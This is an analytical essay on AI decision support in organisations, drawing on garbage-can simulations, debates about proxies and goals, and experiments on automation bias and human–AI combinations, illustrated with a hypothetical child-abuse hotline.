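The result depends heavily on timing. If the second problem had arrived at the start of period 2, the office with better solutions would have solved both problems in period 3, two periods sooner than without the tool. Or if the agency had opened another choice in period 3, the same three people could have solved the second problem there by the end of period 4. The harm came from closing the only available choice before the second problem arrived, not from the better rotas themselves, and any coefficient above two-thirds would have closed it too early. An agency that speeds up its decisions probably needs more frequent chances to reopen them.

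### Better solutions in an overloaded office

The rota example has one choice and two problems, while the full simulation has ten choices and twenty problems, but the simulation's published results can be reused. Because the coefficient multiplies the energy that people spend, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 has almost the same effect as cutting every requirement by a third. A problem that needs 3.3 units at 0.9 takes as much work as one that needs 2.2 at 0.6. The match isn't perfect, because the small starting requirement of each new choice does not shrink, but a good tool should move an office from about the heavy load in the 1972 results to about the moderate one.

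When the load falls from heavy to moderate, the simulated office decides much faster. The total time that its ten choices stay open falls by 29 per cent, from an average of 46.1 periods to 32.9. The time that problems spend attached to choices without a solution falls by only 3 per cent, from 211.1 to 204.3 periods, and the share of choices that the office makes by flight or oversight rises from 64 to 70 per cent.

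The effect also varies with the access structure. The share of choices that solve problems rises from 50 to 60 per cent when each problem can attach to only one choice, but falls from 35 to 4 per cent when problems can attach to any choice. The 4 per cent figure looks like a quirk of the program, whose agents move as a group, so it is a poor basis for planning. It seems more believable that, in general, a better tool speeds up decisions more reliably than it solves problems.

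In the model, no tool can take an office from a moderate load to a light one, where 55 per cent of choices solve problems. That would require a coefficient of 1.2, and the maximum is 1.

Cohen and colleagues did vary the coefficient in one set of runs. It fell from 1 to 0.1 and then recovered over the first ten periods, but its average over those periods was still 0.6. They report that all their conclusions held. These runs tested an irregular supply of solutions, so they are more relevant to a tool that sometimes fails than to one that improves the supply.

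A tool might also produce more solutions without producing better ones. The 1972 program cannot represent this, but Fioretti and Lomi's version can, because its solutions are separate objects that move around. If software filled an office with proposals, more choices with no problem attached would have a solution within reach, and decisions by oversight would presumably increase.

### The tool as a gate

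The uses of AI decision support in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) include two that fit the gate. In triage, AI classifies incoming cases so that managers needn't screen them all. In compression, AI turns a mass of material into readable summaries. Both affect what reaches the person who decides. The paper argues that these uses are attractive even when the AI is imperfectly accurate, because they change how much attention the work requires.

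In the 1972 simulation, the access structure is a table of ones and zeros that determines which problems can reach which choices. A triage tool that closes low-scoring calls before anyone reviews them changes some of the ones to zeros. The table stays fixed during a run, but a tool sorts case by case and sometimes makes mistakes. These are hard to notice because the people making the choice never see the problems the tool kept out.

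The 1972 simulation and Fioretti and Lomi's rebuild produced conflicting results on whether restricting access helps, so they don't settle whether a manager should install a gate. They are more useful for understanding where priorities enter the process. In the 1972 model, only the organisation's structure ranks problems. Under hierarchical access, "important" problems can reach more choices, so somebody must already have decided which problems are important. The hotline agency has never ranked serious injury against the burden of an investigation. If it installs a triage tool, the tool will impose a ranking anyway, because it must let some calls through and hold others back.

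Suppose the vendor sets the gate at 20 per cent. The call about the six-year-old scored 12 per cent, so it never reaches the worker. The manager who would investigate anything above 5 per cent would object, but she never learns of the call. The two managers still disagree about what the agency is for, but now have fewer occasions to discover that. For an organisation with ambiguous goals, the gate is probably the most consequential of the three roles. It's also the easiest to introduce without a debate, because it looks like a way to manage the queue.

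### The tool as a participant

Adding a participant with 0.55 units of energy had nearly the same effect on the rota example as better solutions, which raise the coefficient. But when nobody else is working on a choice, a higher coefficient has no effect because it only multiplies people's effort, while a participant that joins the choice still adds energy. At a coefficient of 0.6, a tool with 0.55 units contributes 0.33 per period and could solve a moderate problem alone in seven periods.

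Under the 1972 rules, this would count as a decision even with no person present. A model that includes a recommendation tool therefore also needs to require that at least one human participant be at the choice when the organisation makes it. This safeguard is weak, because someone who arrives in the seventh period satisfies it even though the tool has done nearly all the work.

A tool that worked on choices alongside people would also draw them towards some choices and away from others, because decision makers in the simulation go to the choice nearest to decision. Suppose two choices each have one moderate problem, and the tool has spent one period on the first. The first now needs 1.87 more units and the second still needs 2.2, so everyone who may work on both goes to the first, even though the tool hasn't recommended anything. The pull may be weaker in practice, because the players in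 Knudsen and colleagues' laboratory version often went to other choices.

The rule that a participant may work on only one choice per period fits software badly. This limit is reasonable for a person, and perhaps for an AI agent with a single assignment, but a scoring tool can process the whole queue at once. It may therefore make more sense to treat the people who build the tools as participants than the tools themselves.

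### Data scientists in three banks

In *AI in the Garbage Cans*, Joshi and Chakraborty (2025) add data scientists to the model to explain a conflict between theory and fieldwork. Theorists expected AI to improve decisions by searching more widely and quickly than people can, but field researchers kept finding experts who were keen to try AI and then rejected its recommendations. Joshi and Chakraborty thought both groups had paid too little attention to the data scientists, who work between the expert and the software.

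They studied three large banks between 2018 and 2020, using 600 hours of on-site observation and informal interviews, 67 formal interviews, and documents such as code, model outputs and slide decks. They found that managers and data scientists had different ideas of rationality. Managers followed a "procedural" rationality, in which they defined a problem first and then searched for an efficient solution. Data scientists followed a "data-induced" rationality, in which they modelled trends in the data and offered the results as solutions to problems the business might have.

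In an invented example, a manager says that too many small firms default on their loans and asks for a way to reduce this. Meanwhile, a data scientist has discovered that customers who stop using the mobile app tend to close their accounts, and is looking for a department that could use this finding. Like the computer in the 1972 paper, the finding is an answer without a question. When the two meet, each can reasonably think the other started in the wrong place, because the manager began with a problem and the data scientist with a finding.

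The banks' AI tools predate the spread of generative AI, so the details of the work have probably changed. Joshi and Chakraborty keep most of the fieldwork findings for a separate paper and use the contrast between the two groups as the main assumption of a simulation.

Each simulated agent is a business manager or a data scientist, with 10 units of energy and a score between 0.5 and 1.0 for how strongly it holds to its kind of rationality. Some agents have the other group's kind of rationality. For example, a manager may want to see the data before defining the problem. Five agents work on each problem. The program deducts energy for differences among agents with the same kind of rationality, for differences between the two kinds, and for random inefficiency.

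This simulation contains no AI. Its published results do not include the number of choices the organisation made by resolution, oversight or flight. They cover five problems, with effective energy between 735 and 787 and conflict waste between 3.67 and 8.52. If these figures share a unit, conflict wasted only about 1 per cent of the groups' energy, and random waste was larger in four of the five cases. The same agent is also listed more than once in two of the five groups.

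Joshi and Chakraborty conclude that conflict makes decisions less effective and that organisations need to manage it. But their program deducts energy for conflict, so the conclusion largely restates an assumption. The simulation cannot show how much such conflict harms a real bank.

Their discussion of goals is more valuable. A bank's control systems compare performance with the goals that senior managers have set, which works only if those goals are right. Data scientists who explore the data freely may find better goals, or may chase novel solutions to problems that no business team has. Training them in the business could reduce the friction, but it might also teach them to think like managers, which would make them less likely to find anything new. Giving data scientists this freedom applies March's idea of discovering goals by acting to a single department, and it carries the same risk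 of excusing drift.

Joshi and Chakraborty planned to add AI next, in one of two forms. The first is a tool that searches more efficiently wherever a person directs it, which is close to raising the solution coefficient. The second is a "counteractor" that chooses for itself where to search and which problems to solve, which makes it a participant. They don't mention a gate.

### The later model with generative AI

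The next version, in *Data Scientists in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi, Chakraborty and Zbaracki, 2025), changes AI's role by adding generative AI as a mediator between data scientists and experts. The paper also looks at decision styles.

Adding data scientists led to fewer decisions by resolution and more by oversight and flight. Generative AI did not cause this shift. A likely explanation is that data scientists bring solutions with no problem attached, which make it easier to reach decisions without solving problems. The simulation does not establish this for real offices.

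Joshi and colleagues also let members' outlooks differ from their jobs, so that a manager could reason like a data scientist, or a data scientist like a manager. This produced more novelty but made coordination harder, and the organisation became less effective when its members were misaligned.

The AI mediator helped participants converge when their outlooks were moderately diverse, but not when diversity was extreme. This is discouraging for organisations with badly conflicting aims, which presumably need a mediator most. Convergence may also be the wrong goal. The two Milwaukee administrators could have converged by splitting the playground budget in half every year, without learning anything about what a playground was for. Because the modellers chose how the mediator behaves, we can't tell from this result whether an actual chatbot could do the same.

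### Better predictions and worse decisions

None of these simulations measures how well a decision meets a goal. Two academics at Kozminski University in Warsaw have argued directly about decision quality in a paper and a published reply.

Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, claims that AI often makes organisations decide less rationally even as its predictions improve. His definition of rationality includes finding the best route to a fixed target, but also noticing when a case doesn't fit the usual categories, seeing a problem in a new way and asking whether the aim is worth pursuing.

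His argument is roughly that an organisation with a complicated goal has to give the software something measurable, so it picks a proxy. The software becomes very good at the proxy. Its score then becomes the default, and staff must make an effort to contest it. The score also leaves out whatever the data left out, as when a welfare system requires a fixed address from a homeless applicant. He argues that people then stop asking whether the proxy was right, because the figures are precise and keep improving.

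That last step is the strongest part of the case, and it applies even if the tool is good. An obviously poor tool might even be safer, since staff would keep questioning it. If organisations find out what they want partly by acting, as the garbage can theorists held, a tool that fixes the target early could interrupt that process. Jemielniak also rightly notes that an employee who is refused promotion can argue with a manager's reasons, but a score is harder to dispute because it looks like a measurement.

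*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) offers some independent support. It deals with choices where neither option is better but the two are not equal either. People can tell such choices from ties and can often settle them by deliberating. The paper argues that the AI agents of the time failed to identify these choices and would struggle to resolve them even if they did identify them. For a recommendation tool, the failure to identify them matters more, because a person still makes the decision and can't see from a ranked list that two of its entries have no common scale.

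In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that all of these failures happen but rejects the general conclusion. She argues that Jemielniak attributes a faith in AI's rationality to organisations at large without naming anyone who holds it, and that he refutes it by citing researchers who were already sceptical. She also objects that he compares AI with an ideal of human judgment. She points out that organisations were filtering out warning signs, and correcting their behaviour without questioning their norms, long before they had AI. Her examples include the decisions that led to the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

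Her most constructive point is that software can make an organisation question itself more, because it leaves patterns of decisions that outsiders can inspect and compare. Her question is whether people and software together learn better than people alone, and she calls the evidence mixed.

Jemielniak and Przegalinska both discuss a US healthcare algorithm that researchers examined in 2019. It used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Jemielniak argues that the system worked exactly as its designers intended, and that its precision hid the gap between cost and need. Przegalinska sees the case as a reason to choose better proxies and audit for bias.

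Her remedy suits that case because most people agree that sicker patients should get more help, so researchers could compare cost with illness and show that cost was the wrong proxy. The hotline agency has no such agreed standard. An audit could show that its score predicts serious injury poorly, but not that serious injury is the wrong thing to predict. So Przegalinska's reply works best where the goal is clear but badly measured, and Jemielniak's worry is hardest to answer where the goal is ambiguous.

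She is right, however, about the human baseline. Jemielniak cites the garbage can model to show that goals develop while people decide, but the simulated organisation in that model had no AI and still left most of its problems unsolved. An agency that has spent ten years avoiding a decision about its goals has little reflective judgment for a tool to destroy.

### Skipping the process and defining the result

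In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, Ethan Mollick (2025) is more optimistic. He accepts that organisations are a mess but suggests that this may not matter. He starts with a study of employees who mapped how their company really worked and found duplicated effort and whole processes whose output nobody used. The chief executive put his head down on the table when a manager walked him through the map.

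Mollick uses the "bitter lesson" to question companies' usual assumption that they must sort out such a mess before they can automate anything. The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew this lesson in 2019 from the history of AI, in which general methods with more computing power repeatedly beat researchers' attempts to build human expertise into their programs. Chess programmers, for example, encoded centuries of advice about openings and king safety. AlphaZero later learned the game without that advice, by playing against itself, and could beat people at it.

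The same may be true of office work. If so, a company could define a good sales report, train AI on examples of good and bad ones, and let it work out how to handle the undocumented procedures. Mollick's evidence for this is slight. He gave the same charting task to an agent whose developers had scripted much of its method and to one that OpenAI had trained on final results. The second found better sources, and its spreadsheet worked while the other's had errors. He said he didn't yet know which was better. Both products date from 2025, so the comparison is of little use now, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

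It depends, as Mollick says openly, on the organisation being able to recognise good output. It deals with unclear technology, one of the three features of an organised anarchy, because nobody needs to understand how the work produces its results. It might also reduce the trouble caused by people drifting in and out, but it does nothing about problematic preferences. The hotline agency could collect 10,000 past calls as training examples, but its two managers would label many of them differently, and the AI would learn whichever labels it received. One reader of the post, a consultant to non-profits, made a similar objection, that trust and social justice are harder to define than a win at chess. Mollick leaves open the possibility that "the Garbage Can wins".

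These three positions lead to different predictions about what would happen if a hundred hotlines installed the same risk score. Jemielniak would expect predictions of injury to improve while staff questioned the target less and less. Przegalinska would expect the hotlines to diverge. Those that audited the score and let workers challenge it would question their aims at least as often as before. If the bitter lesson holds, Mollick's argument implies that hotlines that mapped their procedures first would do no better than those that only defined a good result. Testing the first two predictions would require a record of how often each hotline questioned its aims before installing the score, and few agencies are likely to have kept one.

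## Experiments with a known right answer: when people follow advice and when they do not

Researchers use controlled experiments to study a narrower question than whether a tool makes an organisation question its aims. They set the task and usually know the right answer, so they can see when people were wrong to follow or ignore advice.

### The usual design

In the standard experiment, a participant makes a judgement, receives advice and judges again, and the researcher compares both judgements with the truth. Suppose a participant puts the risk in a case at 30 per cent, a tool puts it at 12, and the participant settles on 21. She has moved 9 of the 18 points between her first figure and the tool's, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The researcher knows how accurate the tool and the unaided participants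 were across all the cases, so he can work out whether 0.5 was too much or too little.

Many researchers leave out the first judgement and compare people who get advice with people who don't. Others look only at how people check a tool's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, a task with a definite right answer.

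In these experiments, everyone has the same goal because the researcher decides what counts as correct. One person is usually responsible for each decision, with no colleague or supervisor who might catch a mistake. The hotline has no agreed goal, and no single person is responsible for each decision.

### Missed events and false instructions

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes a laboratory task that imitates a cockpit. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Over eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events on the map or gauges.

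Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it was an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction was an error of commission.

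Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students who didn't. They gained about 11 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. The total score counts every event equally, but whether the aid helped overall depends on how much worse it is to miss a serious warning than a routine one. So even in this experiment, the researchers made a small decision about goals when they chose how to score it.

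Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (correlation 0.66). They answered this question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

### A second crew member

Skitka then tested whether a colleague would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen and also did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

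Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone, in errors of omission or commission. Across both kinds of crew, the average was 1.85 missed events out of six, or about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, a drop that large should have been easy to detect.

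She discusses two reasons why company might not help. People can distract each other, and they often work less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered, or whether the co-pilots were just busy with their sums.

This result matters for diffuse supervision because the co-pilot had a duty to watch but no button to press. The data office in the hotline example is in a similar position. The student pairs had advantages that an agency's supervisors may lack. They worked on the same task, knew which instruments to trust and agreed on what an error was. But they were undergraduates earning course credit, and a shift supervisor with a career at stake may watch more carefully.

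### Making people accountable

An organisation could instead tell one person that she will be held accountable for the result. The evidence that this works is mixed. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and reported a benefit, which they linked to whether people saw themselves as accountable. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation also cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance.

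Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. When the researchers went back to the data, the pilots' own sense of accountability seemed to matter more. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more.

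If feeling accountable is what matters, naming a responsible official in a policy document may do little, and that feeling is probably harder to keep when supervision is spread across many people.

### Three Dutch experiments

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) examines the same question as the cockpit studies, but in a public body. Dutch participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two.

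For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95 per cent accurate. The researchers made the evaluations and scores conflict, so the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. They then counted how many participants followed the score by dropping the lowest-scoring teacher.

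| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected automation bias to make people follow the algorithm more than the consultants. None of the three studies supported this. Among citizens, the differences between the two were too small to distinguish from chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants.

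The test would not detect a tendency to trust all scores too much, whoever produced them. It also has no right answer, because nobody knows which of the three invented teachers was the worst. It can therefore measure how often people followed advice, but not how often they should have. About nine in ten participants rejected a score just after reading that it was 95 per cent accurate. This looks more like an aversion to scores than good judgement if they believed that figure, but it was sensible if they thought the personnel officer had seen something the score missed.

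### Who had the low score

In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people with a Moroccan background. The researchers predicted selective adherence, meaning that people would follow a low score more readily when it matched a negative stereotype. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent (792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3). The table shows how many dropped the lowest-scoring teacher.

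| | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 2, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Study 3, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The evidence for selective adherence is the difference between 12.3 and 8.6 per cent among citizens. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it significant because they had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test gives 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

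Most of the difference also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the difference was one percentage point. The contrast between the two kinds of advice was not significant, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias. But the study provides only weak support for the common summary that people follow algorithms selectively.

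The result also has a simpler explanation. The teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score, so participants who were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher would have produced the same pattern without considering the score. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to give that name to a teacher with a high score as well.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to drop the teacher with the Moroccan name (two-sided p = 0.020). The paper's abstract mentions only that study 3 found no selective adherence, which understates a significant result in the opposite direction.

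Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most likely reason is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and the survey went out in February. A third of the civil servants named this case when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures were 6.9 per cent for the algorithm and 8.8 per cent for the consultants, a smaller gap that was no longer statistically significant.

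That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a smaller group makes any difference harder to detect. Civil servants who answered through a panel linked to the government may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Professional training is another possibility, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other research has found discrimination among trained officials. Nobody had surveyed the same civil servants before the scandal, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

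### Why students obeyed the aid and citizens ignored the score

The students in the cockpit followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, while the Dutch citizens rejected about nine-tenths of the low scores. One difference is that checking was harder for the students, who had to take their attention off a moving target to look at a gauge. The school board's information was all in one small table.

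Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest experience as another explanation. People in aviation and healthcare work with automation that is usually right and learn to trust it. The Dutch participants read a claim about accuracy but never saw the score turn out to be correct.

An experiment with radiologists fits this second account. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Accuracy fell even though the radiologists were trained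 to read mammograms and could easily check the images in front of them.

These figures do not predict what happens in clinics, because the AI was simulated and few hospitals would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But the figures make it risky to conclude from the Dutch studies that officials will keep questioning a tool after months of seeing it work.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

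The largest collection of this evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most were recommendation tools.

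Vaccaro and colleagues measured augmentation, *J* − *H*, and synergy, *J* − max(*H*, *A*), where *H* is the performance of people alone, *A* that of the AI alone and *J* their joint performance. They divided each difference by its standard deviation, with a small correction, to put different tasks on one scale. The result is called Hedges' *g*, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

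On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Results varied widely, and the combination beat both people alone and AI alone in 44.4 per cent of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. That figure includes very small wins, and many of the results come from the same experiments, so it isn't the chance that a particular office will benefit.

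People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 and the two together 69. In classifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 and the two together 90. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong.

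The effect of combining people and AI also differed significantly by type of task. Decision tasks, in which people choose between options or give a number, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), although this rests on only 34 results and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts, while in most decision tasks both make the whole decision and one answer has to be chosen over the other.

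For an agency whose law requires a person to decide, augmentation is the more relevant comparison, and 0.64 is encouraging. It may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers had published favourable results on augmentation more readily than unfavourable ones. They found no such signs for synergy, but that comparison is hard to use because an agency has to know whether the person or the tool alone does better on its own cases. At the hotline, that would mean agreeing on what a good decision is.

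The experiments are also old for this field. Synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, though the true 2023 value could be zero. But if AI systems now outperform people on more tasks, more of today's combinations fall into the group where adding a person lowered accuracy. It isn't clear which trend has had the larger effect.

### Doctors, language models and planted errors

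More recent trials have tested advice from large language models, mostly with doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians with access to GPT-4 with others using conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI alone outperformed people alone.

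In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of automation bias among physicians with access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI took part. Each worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult the chatbot. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the chatbot, and the group given mistakes scored significantly lower.

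Consulting the chatbot was optional, so nobody pushed these doctors to rely on it. But the trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect help from the good advice rather than harm from the bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison with no advice. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support made their decisions less accurate than they were without any support.

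GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but this hardly affects the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they may also give doctors less practice at catching the ones that remain, as the first ten mammograms seem to have done for the radiologists.

Most of these trials use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, instead tested an AI that made suggestions by voice while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. The study again found signs of overreliance.

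The clearest counterexample comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the appointment with notes on patients who had not. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two groups apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The specialists evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale. The comparison could not test whether they would have caught its errors, because nobody had planted any. Advice that matched what a specialist would have done anyway would also leave no trace in the notes.

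### Explanations, reflection and training

Explanations have not helped on average, although they should if people follow bad advice because they can't see how the tool produced it. In the meta-analysis, synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

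Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments tested explanations unfairly. They checked the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable.

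With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, although that estimate is based on 24 results and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the advice was right. But the studies being compared differed in many other ways, and none in the set varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues say the question needs new experiments.

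The hotline could not easily give its workers this kind of feedback. The worker may hear nothing more about a call she closes unless the child is hurt, and an investigation that prevented an injury looks the same to her as one that was never needed.

Forced reflection makes people think before they can rely on the advice, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the tool's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. Less overreliance does not necessarily mean better decisions, because someone who ignores all advice is never overreliant. A mild reminder seems to do less. In the two-person cockpit experiment, half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and they made as many errors as the others. Telling crews during training that they must check each instruction had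 no significant effect either.

Training that described the errors themselves worked better. Crews who learned that people tend to trust such aids too much followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed as many events when the aid gave no alert, perhaps because silence gives people nothing specific to doubt. Planted errors still affected the physicians after 20 hours of AI training, but all of them had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

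Another approach is to divide the cases between people and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI sorted an image itself when its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and passed the rest to people. Together they reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 for people alone and 75 for the AI alone. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain could be due to chance. The method also needs many cases with agreed answers, so that the AI can learn which cases people get wrong.

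### Two answer keys for the same decisions

All of these measurements need an answer key, and the hotline has at least two because its managers disagree about whether the risk threshold for investigating a call should be 5 or 20 per cent. Suppose a researcher tests a worker on 100 invented calls, 40 of which are disputed because their risk falls between those figures. The tool recommends closing all 40 and is right about the other 60. Without the tool, the worker investigates 20 of the disputed calls and makes ten mistakes on the clear ones. With its help, she avoids those ten mistakes but still investigates 20 of the disputed calls.

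| Share of decisions marked correct | Key with a 5% threshold | Key with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 70% | 70% |
| Tool alone | 60% | 100% |
| Worker with tool | 80% | 80% |
| Gain or loss against the better of the two | +10 points | −20 points |

Everyone in the experiment behaves the same way in both columns. With the 5 per cent answer key, the worker and the tool do well together and the agency should keep the pairing. With the 20 per cent key, the worker only makes the results worse. The key also changes how her mistakes are classified. The disputed calls she closed on the tool's advice count as automation bias under the 5 per cent key, and the ones she investigated against its advice count as algorithm aversion under the 20 per cent key.

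Hullman, Kale and Hartline, in a critique that Berger and colleagues cite, argue that in many experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the correct response. Researchers can fix this by giving participants better cues or explaining the scoring. At the hotline, however, neither better cues nor feedback on outcomes would settle which key to use.

The usual experiment has one participant and one answer key, so it also can't show what two managers would do if they discovered they had been grading the same worker's decisions differently.

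## Experiments where the goal is vague or disputed

To find out whether a tool has changed how the worker weighs injuries against investigations, a researcher needs a task with competing aims and no correct answer, because neither of the two managers' answer keys would show such a change. Green and Chen (2021) built two such tasks in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

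### A score can change the weights

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online, without requiring any expertise. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, where preventing missed court dates and new arrests competes with the defendant's liberty. The others considered government loans for home improvements, where avoiding defaults competes with helping low-income people who can't get affordable loans from a bank. Half the participants in each setting saw a score giving the chance of a bad outcome in steps of ten percentage points, but no recommended decision.

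If people who see a score reject more applicants, they may have raised their estimates of the risk or may be giving the same risk more weight against the other aims. Earlier experiments with 83 law students and 340 judges had found that scores can change simulated sentences, but couldn't separate these two explanations. Asking everyone for both an estimate and a decision would not have separated them either, because a question about risk makes even people who haven't seen a score think about it.

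Green and Chen therefore had different people estimate risks and make decisions. A quarter of the participants each estimated the risk in 40 cases, and the rest each made decisions in 30. Both groups saw cases from the same pool of 300 per setting. For each case, Green and Chen used the average estimate from people who had seen the score to approximate what deciders who had also seen it believed. They did the same for people without the score.

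They then fitted a curve relating the chance of a refusal to the perceived risk. If *r* is perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the log-odds of rejecting a loan were −4.15 + 0.60*r* without the score and −3.41 + 0.65*r* with it. Had the score changed only people's estimates, the two curves would have been the same. The average applicant's perceived risk was 38.5 per cent without the score and 24.3 per cent with it, and the curves turn those figures into the following chances of rejection:

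| | Perceived risk | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 38.5% | 14% |
| If the score had changed only the estimate | 24.3% | 6% |
| With the score | 24.3% | 14% |

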